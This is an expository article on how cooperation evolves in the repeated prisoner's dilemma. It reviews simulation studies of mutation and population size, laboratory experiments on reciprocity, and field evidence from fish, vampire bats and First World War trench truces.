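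The simulations began with one-state defectors and set no limit on the number of states. In each generation, players met in random pairs, left offspring in proportion to their scores and occasionally mutated. To separate real changes from short-lived mutants, the researchers recorded which strategies made up at least 90 per cent of the population. They then checked whether each population had left an equilibrium through an indirect invasion, in which neutral mutants are followed by a profitable one. Indirect invasions accounted for over 80 per cent of the transitions in populations of more than 500, and all of them in populations of 1,000.

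They also tested whether the common strategies were equilibria. An automaton has finitely many states, so a program can work out the partner's best move in each state and compare the resulting score with what the strategy earns against itself. Large populations spent almost all their time at strategies that passed this test. They kept reaching equilibria and then leaving them in the ways the theory predicts, so the collapses did not come from settling on poor strategies.

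Short simulations can miss the collapse and return of cooperation. Axelrod's 1987 evolutionary simulation allowed 2⁷⁰ strategies that remembered three rounds, but ran only 20 players for 50 to 150 generations. It produced many strategies resembling tit-for-tat, and some cycles. In 1993 Fogel saw cooperation emerge from a population of defectors, but ran at most 1,000 generations, too few to show whether it would last. Lindgren found repeated cycles in runs of up to 90,000 generations.

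García and van Veelen conclude that cleverer strategies cannot end the cycles, because their theorem covers strategies of any complexity. They expect the amount of cooperation to depend more on how new strategies arise.

### How three strategies overstate cooperation

The set of strategies in a model can favour cooperation before selection has any effect. If always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and always-defect are equally common and play very long games, a player cooperates in 5 of the 9 possible player-partner pairings (56 per cent). Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak proved that the figure is exactly 50 per cent when players choose at random among all strategies that respond only to the partner's last move (*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, 2023).

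García and Traulsen accept the model of Imhof and colleagues as an illustration of cycles but consider it a poor explanation of cooperation, because two of its three strategies cooperate with cooperators and only one always defects. When selection is weak, this imbalance alone makes cooperative strategies more common. They compared the three-strategy model with larger sets of strategies in simulations with a temptation payoff of 4, mostly in populations of 20. Cooperation was modestly but noticeably higher in the three-strategy model.

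The strategies it leaves out are sometimes important. One of them cooperates once and then defects for the rest of the game. Modellers would normally discard it as pointless, but it could be about as common as always-defect. Tit-for-tat and always-defect became the two most common strategies again only under very strong selection. García and Traulsen do not object to small models, but they ask researchers to check the results against a set of strategies chosen without bias.

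### When frequent mutation helps cooperation

Many simulations assume that mutations are so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. This saves a lot of computing time, but it gives always-cooperate time to replace every reciprocator before a defector arrives.

Tkadlec and colleagues varied the mutation rate in very long donation games. In each generation, every player adopted a random strategy with probability equal to the mutation rate. Otherwise, the player compared scores with another player and was more likely to copy that player's strategy if it had scored higher. When mutations were extremely rare, populations cooperated little unless the benefit to the recipient was more than twice the cost to the donor. At higher mutation rates, they could cooperate much of the time even with smaller benefits. For 100 players who responded only to their partner's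 last move, cooperation was highest at mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03, or one to three mutants per generation on average.

A model with three strategies shows how this works. The benefit is 1, the cost 0.7, and generous players forgive a tenth of defections. In a population of 100, the results were:

| Mutation rate | Typical population |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (no selection) | A third of each strategy, 57% cooperation |
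| Slightly below 1 | Always-defect most common |
| 0.025 to 0.063 | Mostly generous players, about 90% cooperation |
| 0.004 or less | Almost entirely always-defect |

Without always-cooperate players, generous players must make up about 26 per cent of this population to outscore defectors. A single generous mutant is very unlikely to spread that far, but a steady supply of them makes it easier. Once generous players are common, mutation also protects cooperation by supplying a few defectors. An always-cooperate player loses 0.7 points per round against a defector, while a generous player loses only 0.07, so even a few defectors give generous players a steady advantage over the always-cooperate players who would otherwise drift in.

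Tkadlec and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing always-cooperate with a second copy of always-defect. Mutation then introduced defectors twice as often as generous players, yet cooperation remained high at all low mutation rates. When mutations are rare, always-cooperate harms cooperation more than extra defectors do, because it helps defectors take over.

*When and how does mutation-generated variation promote the evolution of cooperation?* disputes how general the benefit is, arguing that the variation created by mutation usually helps unconditional defectors most, since they gain directly from new cooperators. This happens in the three-strategy example when every player chooses at random, with defectors averaging 0.37 points per round, generous players 0.18 and always-cooperate players −0.03. According to the paper, mutation helps cooperation only under special conditions,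 such as intermediate rates, and does so through encounters with the mutants' descendants. The paper also argues that the extra cooperation does not come from players who set off reciprocity in their partners.

### Population size

In Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, the effect of mutation is much larger because the populations are larger. One set of simulations used donation games with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.95, so mutual cooperation brought each player only 0.05 points per round. Players remembered one round, including their own move. Nowak counted a population as cooperative once its average payoff rose above 90 per cent of the payoff for full cooperation, and until it fell below 70 per cent. For 1,000 players under fairly strong selection, the results were:

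| Mutation rate | State of the population |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.0001 | More time in defection than in cooperation |
| 0.0003 to 0.04 | Cooperative more than 90% of the time |
| Above 0.05 | Nearly always between the two |

At the highest rates, random changes overwhelm selection, and successful strategies cannot stay common.

More frequent mutation shortens periods of defection in populations of every size, up to the point where it overwhelms selection. At very low mutation rates and somewhat weaker selection, defection lasted about 270,000 generations at a time among 100 players and 80,000 among 1,000. At a mutation rate of about 0.005, it lasted only a few hundred generations.

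The effect of mutation on how long periods of cooperation last depends on population size. With 100 players, more mutation always shortened them. With 1,000 players, they lasted longest at a mutation rate of about 0.0003, where they averaged roughly 50,000 generations, 2.5 times as long as at very low rates. With 500 players, their length also had a local peak of about 15,000 generations, slightly shorter than at the lowest rates.

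Nowak attributes the difference to drift. Cooperation usually ends because reciprocators gradually become too lenient. In this game, generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive at most 1 − c/b = 5 per cent of defections. In a small population, chance can quickly push forgiveness above this limit. Chance changes a large population more slowly, and frequent mutation slows the drift towards always-cooperate further by maintaining a variety of strategies.

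At a given strength of selection, a smaller gain from cooperation requires a larger population. When Nowak raised the cost to 0.99 and kept selection at the weaker of these two strengths, cooperation failed entirely in populations below about 2,500. In larger populations, cooperation increased with size, and average payoffs reached 91 per cent of the maximum with 100,000 players. Under the stronger selection, 1,000 players were enough for payoffs to reach about 93 per cent. But extremely strong selection hindered cooperation. Among 100 players with a cost of 0.95, cooperation prevailed at most about 15 per cent of the time, because players almost never copied a lower scorer, so the population could rarely escape defection by luck.

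A large population helps cooperation when many mutants appear in every generation, but not when mutations are rare. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 0.01, there are ten mutants per generation. Tkadlec and colleagues proved that in their three-strategy model, a very large population with extremely rare mutations spends almost all its time at always-defect. Generous players then have to start from a single mutant and reach their threshold by luck, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the population grows.

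### What separates the two camps

The simulations that find frequent collapse and those that find lasting cooperation make very different assumptions:

| | García and van Veelen | Tkadlec and colleagues | Nowak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players | 512 or 1,024 | Mostly 100 | Up to 100,000, often 1,000 |
| Mutants per generation | 0.05 or 0.1 | 1 to 3 at the best rates | 10 in the standard case |
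| Strategies | Any finite automaton | Mostly responses to the partner's last move | Memory of one or two rounds |
| Where mutants come from | Small changes to an existing strategy | Random draws from all strategies | Random draws that favour extreme strategies |
| Length of game | 4 rounds on average | Endless | Mostly endless |

For similar numbers of players, Nowak's populations therefore receive about a hundred times as many mutants as García and van Veelen's.

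The mutants' strategies also differ. A strategy with a memory of one round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round. Nowak gave each probability a one-third chance of being almost 0, a one-third chance of being almost 1, and otherwise a random value in between. One mutant in 81 is then very close to tit-for-tat, so with ten mutants per generation, one appears about every eight generations. If all four probabilities were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, only one mutant in 100 million would have all of them within 0.01 of tit-for-tat's.

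This choice affects the results considerably. Without the preference for extreme values, payoffs stayed low in many games. Nowak also cites earlier work, including a 2012 study by García and Traulsen, in which mutants that resembled their parents led to less cooperation. A population of defectors can produce a reciprocator in one step when mutants are drawn at random from the whole set, but small changes may require several steps, and the mutant at each step has to survive.

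Long games also help, because the one point that tit-for-tat loses to a defector in the first round hardly matters. Nowak found similar results when each round had a 0.001 chance of being the last, but those games average 1,000 rounds. His results don't show what frequent mutation would do in games of four rounds, where each first-round loss matters much more.

These results are consistent with the finding that a population can leave any equilibrium. In Nowak's simulations, cooperation still breaks down, but only after thousands of generations, and it takes much less time to return. Cooperation lasts in these models because of this slow collapse and quick recovery, even though no strategy holds the population permanently. The results also fit García and van Veelen's conclusion that how new strategies arise matters more than how sophisticated they are, although their own simulations spent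 more time in defection. A little assortment can raise the level of cooperation without ending the cycles.

The realistic mutation rate depends on who is playing. One random change per hundred players per generation is very frequent if strategies are inherited, but it may not be for people, who can try something new whenever they like. Tkadlec and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed strategies at random far more often than models with rare mutations allow.

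## Experiments with people and observations of animals and soldiers

In simulations, researchers choose the strategies and the rule by which players copy successful ones. In laboratory experiments, people bring their own strategies, and researchers control only the payoffs, the continuation probability w and who meets whom. Field researchers control none of these, so they also have to show that the animals or soldiers they studied were in a prisoner's dilemma.

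### How a laboratory creates an open-ended game

After each round, a computer decides at random whether the same pair plays another round, and everyone knows the probability. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. When a game ends, the players start another with new anonymous partners. A session of about an hour can contain dozens of games, which gives people time to learn which choices earn more.

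When players in a small group are paired at random, they may meet the same person twice. Some researchers therefore split the group into halves and pair each member of one half with each member of the other only once, in an order that prevents a player's behaviour from affecting future partners through other players. Random pairing allows more games. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of 15 papers with 2,415 players, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) found no difference in first-round cooperation between the two methods.

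Players respond much more strongly to w once they have experience. Roth and Murnighan's subjects played only one game at each value of w, against a programmed opponent, and raising w from 0.105 to 0.895 increased first-round cooperation only from 19 to 36 per cent. Using data from later experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, with the same payoffs, this change in w raises cooperation by 13 percentage points in a player's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth.

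Cooperation also depends on whether players know when the game will end, not only on how many rounds they expect. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of known length, keeping the expected number of rounds the same. People cooperated more in the games that ended at random.

Most of this cooperation seems to be strategic. The survey describes an experiment by Reuben and Suetens in which players could choose one move in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. They defected more often when the round was the last, and few then returned a partner's cooperation. Gender, training in economics and attitudes to risk had no consistent effect on cooperation in games where it could be an equilibrium.

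### Where cooperation grew and where it decayed

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, studied 266 students at New York University. The payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 were fixed, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and w was 1/2 or 3/4. Each of the six combinations of R and w had three sessions of 12 to 20 people, who played between 23 and 77 games with randomly chosen partners.

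The table compares the threshold share of reciprocators, x*, with the percentage of players who cooperated in the first round of a game:

| w | R | Threshold share | Cooperated in their first game | Average over all games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 32 | none | 34% | 10% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
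| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

With R = 32 and w = 1/2, even grim trigger players cannot deter defection, because w would have to be at least 0.72. Under these conditions, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to 6 per cent in games that began after 110 rounds of play.

Mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium in the other five combinations, but cooperation still fell from 31 to 22 per cent on average in the two with thresholds above one half. In one of these, R = 32 with w = 3/4, only punishments harsher than tit-for-tat's could have sustained cooperation, because by Axelrod and Hamilton's formula a tit-for-tat population needs a w of at least 0.9 to keep out players who alternate between defecting and cooperating. Cooperation rose from 47 to 71 per cent in the three combinations with thresholds below one half.

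The starting shares fit the theory in four of these five cases. Cooperation declined when it began below the threshold and usually grew when it began above it. The exception is R = 48 with w = 1/2, where 57 per cent of players cooperated at first, well above the threshold of 38 per cent, but cooperation averaged only 39 per cent over all games. Some of the early cooperators may not have been reciprocators. Also, half of all games at this w end after one round, so a player who cooperates with a defector often has no later round in which to limit the loss.

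People also learn from the few partners they meet, not from the population average. In this experiment, players whose last partner had opened with cooperation were 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to open with it too, depending on the combination. In most combinations, players were also more likely to cooperate after a long game than after a short one. A small group can therefore move towards defection if, by chance, its members meet several defectors or play several short games. Three of the nine sessions with thresholds below one half ended with less cooperation than they began with.

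Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a model of this learning to each player's choices and used it to simulate 1,000 longer sessions for each combination of R and w. Cooperation fell close to its level in one-round games wherever the threshold was above one half. With R = 48, it became almost universal when w = 3/4 but stayed at about 40 per cent when w = 1/2.

Because the researchers set the payoffs and w themselves, these sessions are strong evidence that unfavourable conditions cause a group to shift to defection. They are much weaker evidence about how a group recovers, because at least a third of the players in every combination cooperated at the start, so no group began with only defectors, and random pairing prevented reciprocators from forming clusters.

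### The threshold share as a predictor

In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette tested the threshold on many more games. They call it the size of the basin of attraction of always-defect, and define it as the highest probability of meeting a grim trigger player at which always-defect is still the better choice. Their formula uses two numbers, the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector, both measured against the gain from mutual cooperation:

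g = (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P).

The basin then has the size

(1 − w)ℓ / [1 − (1 − w)(1 + g − ℓ)].

Multiplying the top and bottom by R − P gives the formula for x*, because grim trigger players earn the same here as tit-for-tat players would.

Economists call cooperation risk dominant when the threshold is below one half, because a player who thinks a partner is equally likely to be a reciprocator or a defector then does better by reciprocating. Across the survey's 32 combinations of payoffs and w, 56 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of their seventh game when cooperation was risk dominant, and 16 per cent did when it was not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 63 and 20 per cent.

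Most people do not cooperate when the threshold is just below one half. With w = 7/8, 86 per cent cooperated in the seventh game when the threshold was about 5 per cent, but only 30 to 35 per cent did in two treatments with thresholds of 29 and 35 per cent. Below one half, each rise of ten percentage points in the threshold reduced cooperation among experienced players by about eleven points. Above one half, cooperation was already low and the exact threshold had no clear effect.

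The threshold can predict behaviour even when the starting share of reciprocators is unknown, because people start out similarly in most experiments, with perhaps a third to a half cooperating. A low threshold is therefore likely to be below the starting share and a high one above it. Another measure, the gap between w and the value at which cooperation becomes risk dominant, predicts behaviour about as well. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not establish which measure is better because the two are so closely correlated in past experiments (−0.92).

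### The strategies people use

Players' moves don't always reveal their strategies. If two players cooperate throughout, they could be using always-cooperate, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Researchers can estimate which mixture of strategies, with occasional mistakes, would most probably have produced all the observed moves. They can also ask players to specify their strategies. In an experiment published in 2019, Dal Bó and Fréchette had people specify a strategy as well as choose moves round by round, and found that the two methods broadly agreed.

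The table gives the strategies people specified, as reported in the survey. The payoffs are the same as in the 2011 experiment.

| w | R | Threshold share | Always-defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 32 | none | 53% | 6% | 5% | 14% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 25% | 36% | 19% | 3% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 47% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 12% | 35% | 30% | 0% |
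| 0.9 | 32 | 22% | 14% | 17% | 39% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 10% | 22% | 6% | 25% | 0% |

Always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat account for most of the strategies in nearly all the experiments in the survey. Win-stay, lose-shift, which does well in many simulations, is rare among people.

Players who always cooperated never made up more than 8 per cent of participants in this experiment, and they made up 2 per cent at w = 0.9 with R = 32. In those conditions, they would have to make up 20 per cent of an otherwise tit-for-tat population before a lone defector earned more than the rest of the population. So the drift toward unconditional cooperation that lets defectors in during long simulations had not gone far. But a session lasts only dozens of games, so it cannot rule out such drift over thousands of generations.

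For cooperation to return without a cluster, suspicious tit-for-tat players have to be common where defection prevails. They were most common there, but there were still too few of them. With R = 32 and w = 3/4, a lone tit-for-tat player would out-earn the defectors only if suspicious tit-for-tat players made up about half of a population of defectors, and only 12 per cent of people chose suspicious tit-for-tat.

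### How people forgive when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a donation game with w = 7/8. The players knew that a computer would change some of their moves to the opposite, and in the main treatments it changed one in eight. They were told when it had changed their own move but not when it had changed their partner's, so they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

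When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, always-defect was the only equilibrium. It was also the most common strategy, at 29 per cent, and earned the most. Players still cooperated in 32 per cent of moves. When the benefit was 2, 2.5 or 4 times the cost, they cooperated in 49 to 61 per cent of moves, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones.

Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency, which is letting a first defection pass, from forgiveness, which is returning to cooperation after punishing. Both were more common when the computer changed some moves. With a benefit of four times the cost, the results were:

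| Share of moves changed | Let the first defection pass | Returned to cooperation after punishing | All moves that were cooperative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 19% | 78% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% | 82% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% | 59% |

Many players explained afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. They rarely used ordinary tit-for-tat, which made up 7 per cent of strategies when one move in eight changed. Tit-for-two-tats was more common, as were versions of grim trigger that gave up on the partner only after two or three bad rounds. Most of these players seem to have counted defections, which requires remembering more than one round, rather than forgiving at random as generous tit-for-tat players do.

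Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that a player who alternated between defecting and cooperating could have invaded a tit-for-two-tats population in every treatment, but hardly anyone played that way. Leniency therefore succeeded partly because the other players did not exploit it the way some programs did in Axelrod's second tournament. The experiment does not show whether lenient players would have become stricter if such exploiters had appeared.

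Defectors were also more common when mistakes were frequent. Always-defect made up 7 per cent of strategies when the computer changed no moves and 23 per cent when it changed one in eight, although defectors earned little in either case. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, reports that Camerer and colleagues replicated the study in 2016, with a statistically significant result in the same direction.

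### Why some people keep defecting

People who always defect may expect others to do the same. According to *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, players who use different strategies hold different beliefs about their partners, and mostly choose strategies that suit those beliefs. They tend to underestimate how many others use less cooperative strategies. This optimism slows the collapse of cooperation when players know which round is last. When they don't know, their beliefs stay so varied that a group has trouble settling on either cooperation or defection.

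In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) studied how people form these beliefs. At Purdue University, 394 students played 25 games with w = 3/4 and the same payoffs as in the 2011 experiment. They picked one of ten strategies at the start of each game, and a computer carried it out. In the first and last games, they also estimated how many others had picked each strategy.

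Gill and Rosokha looked for two kinds of player. Level-1 players believe that others choose among the ten strategies at random, and level-2 players believe that others are level-1 players. Both kinds choose roughly the best reply to what they believe. A substantial fraction of the students fitted one of the two descriptions. The share who fitted level-2 rose with experience and was larger among students who scored higher on a reasoning test.

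Two students could both pick always-defect, one because they expected a random mixture of strategies and the other because they expected defectors. They would make the same moves, but evidence that others cooperate might affect them differently. An earlier analysis of the same data found that meeting a cooperative partner made players more hopeful about others and more cooperative in later games.

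Higher scorers did not cooperate more in this experiment. In earlier work, Proto and colleagues had found that higher scorers cooperated more because they made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. Here the computer removed that advantage by carrying out everyone's strategy perfectly. The contrast suggests that cooperation between people sometimes breaks down because of such mistakes rather than greed.

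### Fish that trade eggs and inspect predators

Tit-for-tat attracted biologists because it needs little memory and no foresight, so animals might use it. But field biologists can't assign payoffs. They would have to measure how each combination of moves affects survival or reproduction to show that animals are in a prisoner's dilemma, and then show that the animals respond to their partners' defections.

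Black hamlets, small reef fish of the western Atlantic, produce both eggs and sperm. When two fish spawn, each divides its eggs into batches, and they take turns releasing a batch for the other to fertilise. Eggs take more energy to produce than sperm, so a fish might gain by fertilising its partner's eggs and keeping its own for another mate. Eric Fischer, who studied hamlets in the 1980s, interpreted their turn-taking as a form of tit-for-tat, in which a fish withholds eggs from a partner that fails to reciprocate.

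Richard Connor offered another explanation in 1992. Dividing the eggs into batches gives the partner a reason to stay even if nobody retaliates. If there are five batches, a fish that leaves after fertilising the first loses the chance to fertilise the other four and has little spawning time left to find a new partner. Leaving may then earn less than trading, in which case T is below R and the fish are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Both explanations are consistent with the fish taking turns, but they differ on how quickly a deserter could find another partner, which also determines whether free riders succeed in the models Brembs reviewed.

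Sticklebacks sometimes leave their shoal to approach a predator and inspect it. Two fish that go together share the danger, but each would be safer if it stayed slightly behind. In 1987 Manfred Milinski tested single sticklebacks in a tank with a predator behind glass at one end, using a mirror to give each fish an apparent companion. A mirror parallel to the tank made a reflection that kept up with the fish, while an angled mirror made one that seemed to fall behind. The sticklebacks went closer to the predator when the companion kept up, which Milinski took as evidence of tit-for-tat.

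Critics replied that a stickleback merely trying to stay near its companion would also go further with the parallel mirror and turn back with the angled one, without keeping track of cooperation. Milinski and colleagues answered with a study of small groups, in which particular pairs of fish inspected the predator together more often than expected by chance. This suggests that sticklebacks remember partners, as reciprocity requires, but they could also prefer a familiar companion for other reasons. The mirror experiment is also limited because a reflection only follows the fish's own movements, so it can never be the first to defect or to resume cooperating.

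### Vampire bats and the wider dispute about animals

Vampire bats give the best animal evidence of help between partners who meet repeatedly. A bat that fails to find blood for two or three nights may starve, but a roost-mate will sometimes regurgitate part of its meal for it. A recently fed bat gives up less survival time than the hungry one gains, so both can benefit if they take turns. Gerald Wilkinson reported in 1984 that bats in Costa Rica shared blood mainly with relatives and roost-mates they often associated with.

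Tim Clutton-Brock argued in 2009 that clear cases of reciprocity between unrelated animals were rare. He thought that in many apparent cases, both partners gained at once or one had manipulated the other into helping. Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary argued in 2011 that interactions in nature seldom match the assumptions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Much of the early evidence for reciprocity among the bats came from relatives, who have a reason to help without any return. A hungry bat might also get food by harassing a fed one.

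In a study published in 2013, Gerald Carter and Wilkinson tested these alternatives in a captive colony. They kept one bat at a time from feeding, returned it to the others and recorded who fed it. The amount of food a bat had received from a partner predicted the amount it gave that partner far better than kinship did, and harassment did not explain the donations. In later work, Carter and colleagues found that unfamiliar bats groomed each other before they began to share food. A lone tit-for-tat player cannot spread among defectors because it loses in its first exchange with each of them, and starting with small favours limits that loss.

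The reply answers the objection about kinship better than the one about payoffs. It shows that giving and receiving go together over many months, but not that a bat refuses a partner each time that partner refuses it. A bat with several partners can also tolerate a temporary failure by one of them. This is reciprocity in a broad sense, probably closer to generous than to strict tit-for-tat.

No one observed defectors taking over a population in these studies. Biologists chose the hamlets, sticklebacks and bats because they cooperate, and a population in which reciprocity had died out would have left them nothing to study. The animal cases can therefore show that reciprocity survives under natural conditions, but not how often it fails. To test whether it resists greedy newcomers, researchers would have to introduce partners who take help and never return it, then follow the whole group long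 enough to see whether defection spreads.

### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's best-known historical example is the Western Front in the First World War, where opposing soldiers in some sectors avoided killing each other for long periods. He relied on a history by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had collected evidence from soldiers' diaries, letters and memoirs. In Axelrod's account, the players were the small units facing each other across no man's land. Each would gain by weakening the enemy without suffering losses itself, but both preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing.

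The conditions resembled those of a game with a high w. The same units faced each other for days or weeks, and departing soldiers could explain the local arrangements to their replacements. Truces often began with pauses at mealtimes or in bad weather. Snipers showed that they could retaliate by firing repeatedly at one spot on a wall to prove their accuracy, and soldiers might answer each shot that broke the arrangement with two or three of their own. Artillery crews kept firing to satisfy their commanders, but they fired at the same places and times each day so that the enemy could stay out of the way.

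The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in 2008 that the soldiers were not in a prisoner's dilemma. A man who fired from a trench put himself in danger, and his shot did almost nothing to improve his own chances of surviving the war. If restraint was the safer choice for each soldier, T was below R and mutual restraint needed no threat of retaliation. In Axelrod and Hamilton's formula, both fractions would be negative, so the truce could last even with w at zero. On this view, the commanders had the harder problem of making their men fight.

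Axelrod's players, however, were units, which might benefit from a weaker enemy in the next major battle even if no single soldier did. The displays of marksmanship and the heavy reprisals also suggest that soldiers thought restraint needed enforcing, though they could have had other reasons, such as deterring an aggressive officer or a newly arrived unit on the other side. The records show what soldiers did and how they explained it, but they don't give the four payoffs, and an enemy's advantage from an unanswered attack probably varied from one sector to another.

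The end of many truces fits either view. Headquarters ordered small raids on enemy trenches, and soldiers could not fake these as they could fake rifle or artillery fire, because a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties. Each raid provoked retaliation, and the old arrangements broke down. Cooperation collapsed because commanders imposed defection, which changed the game for everyone in the sector, rather than because greedy soldiers earned more than reciprocators and spread.
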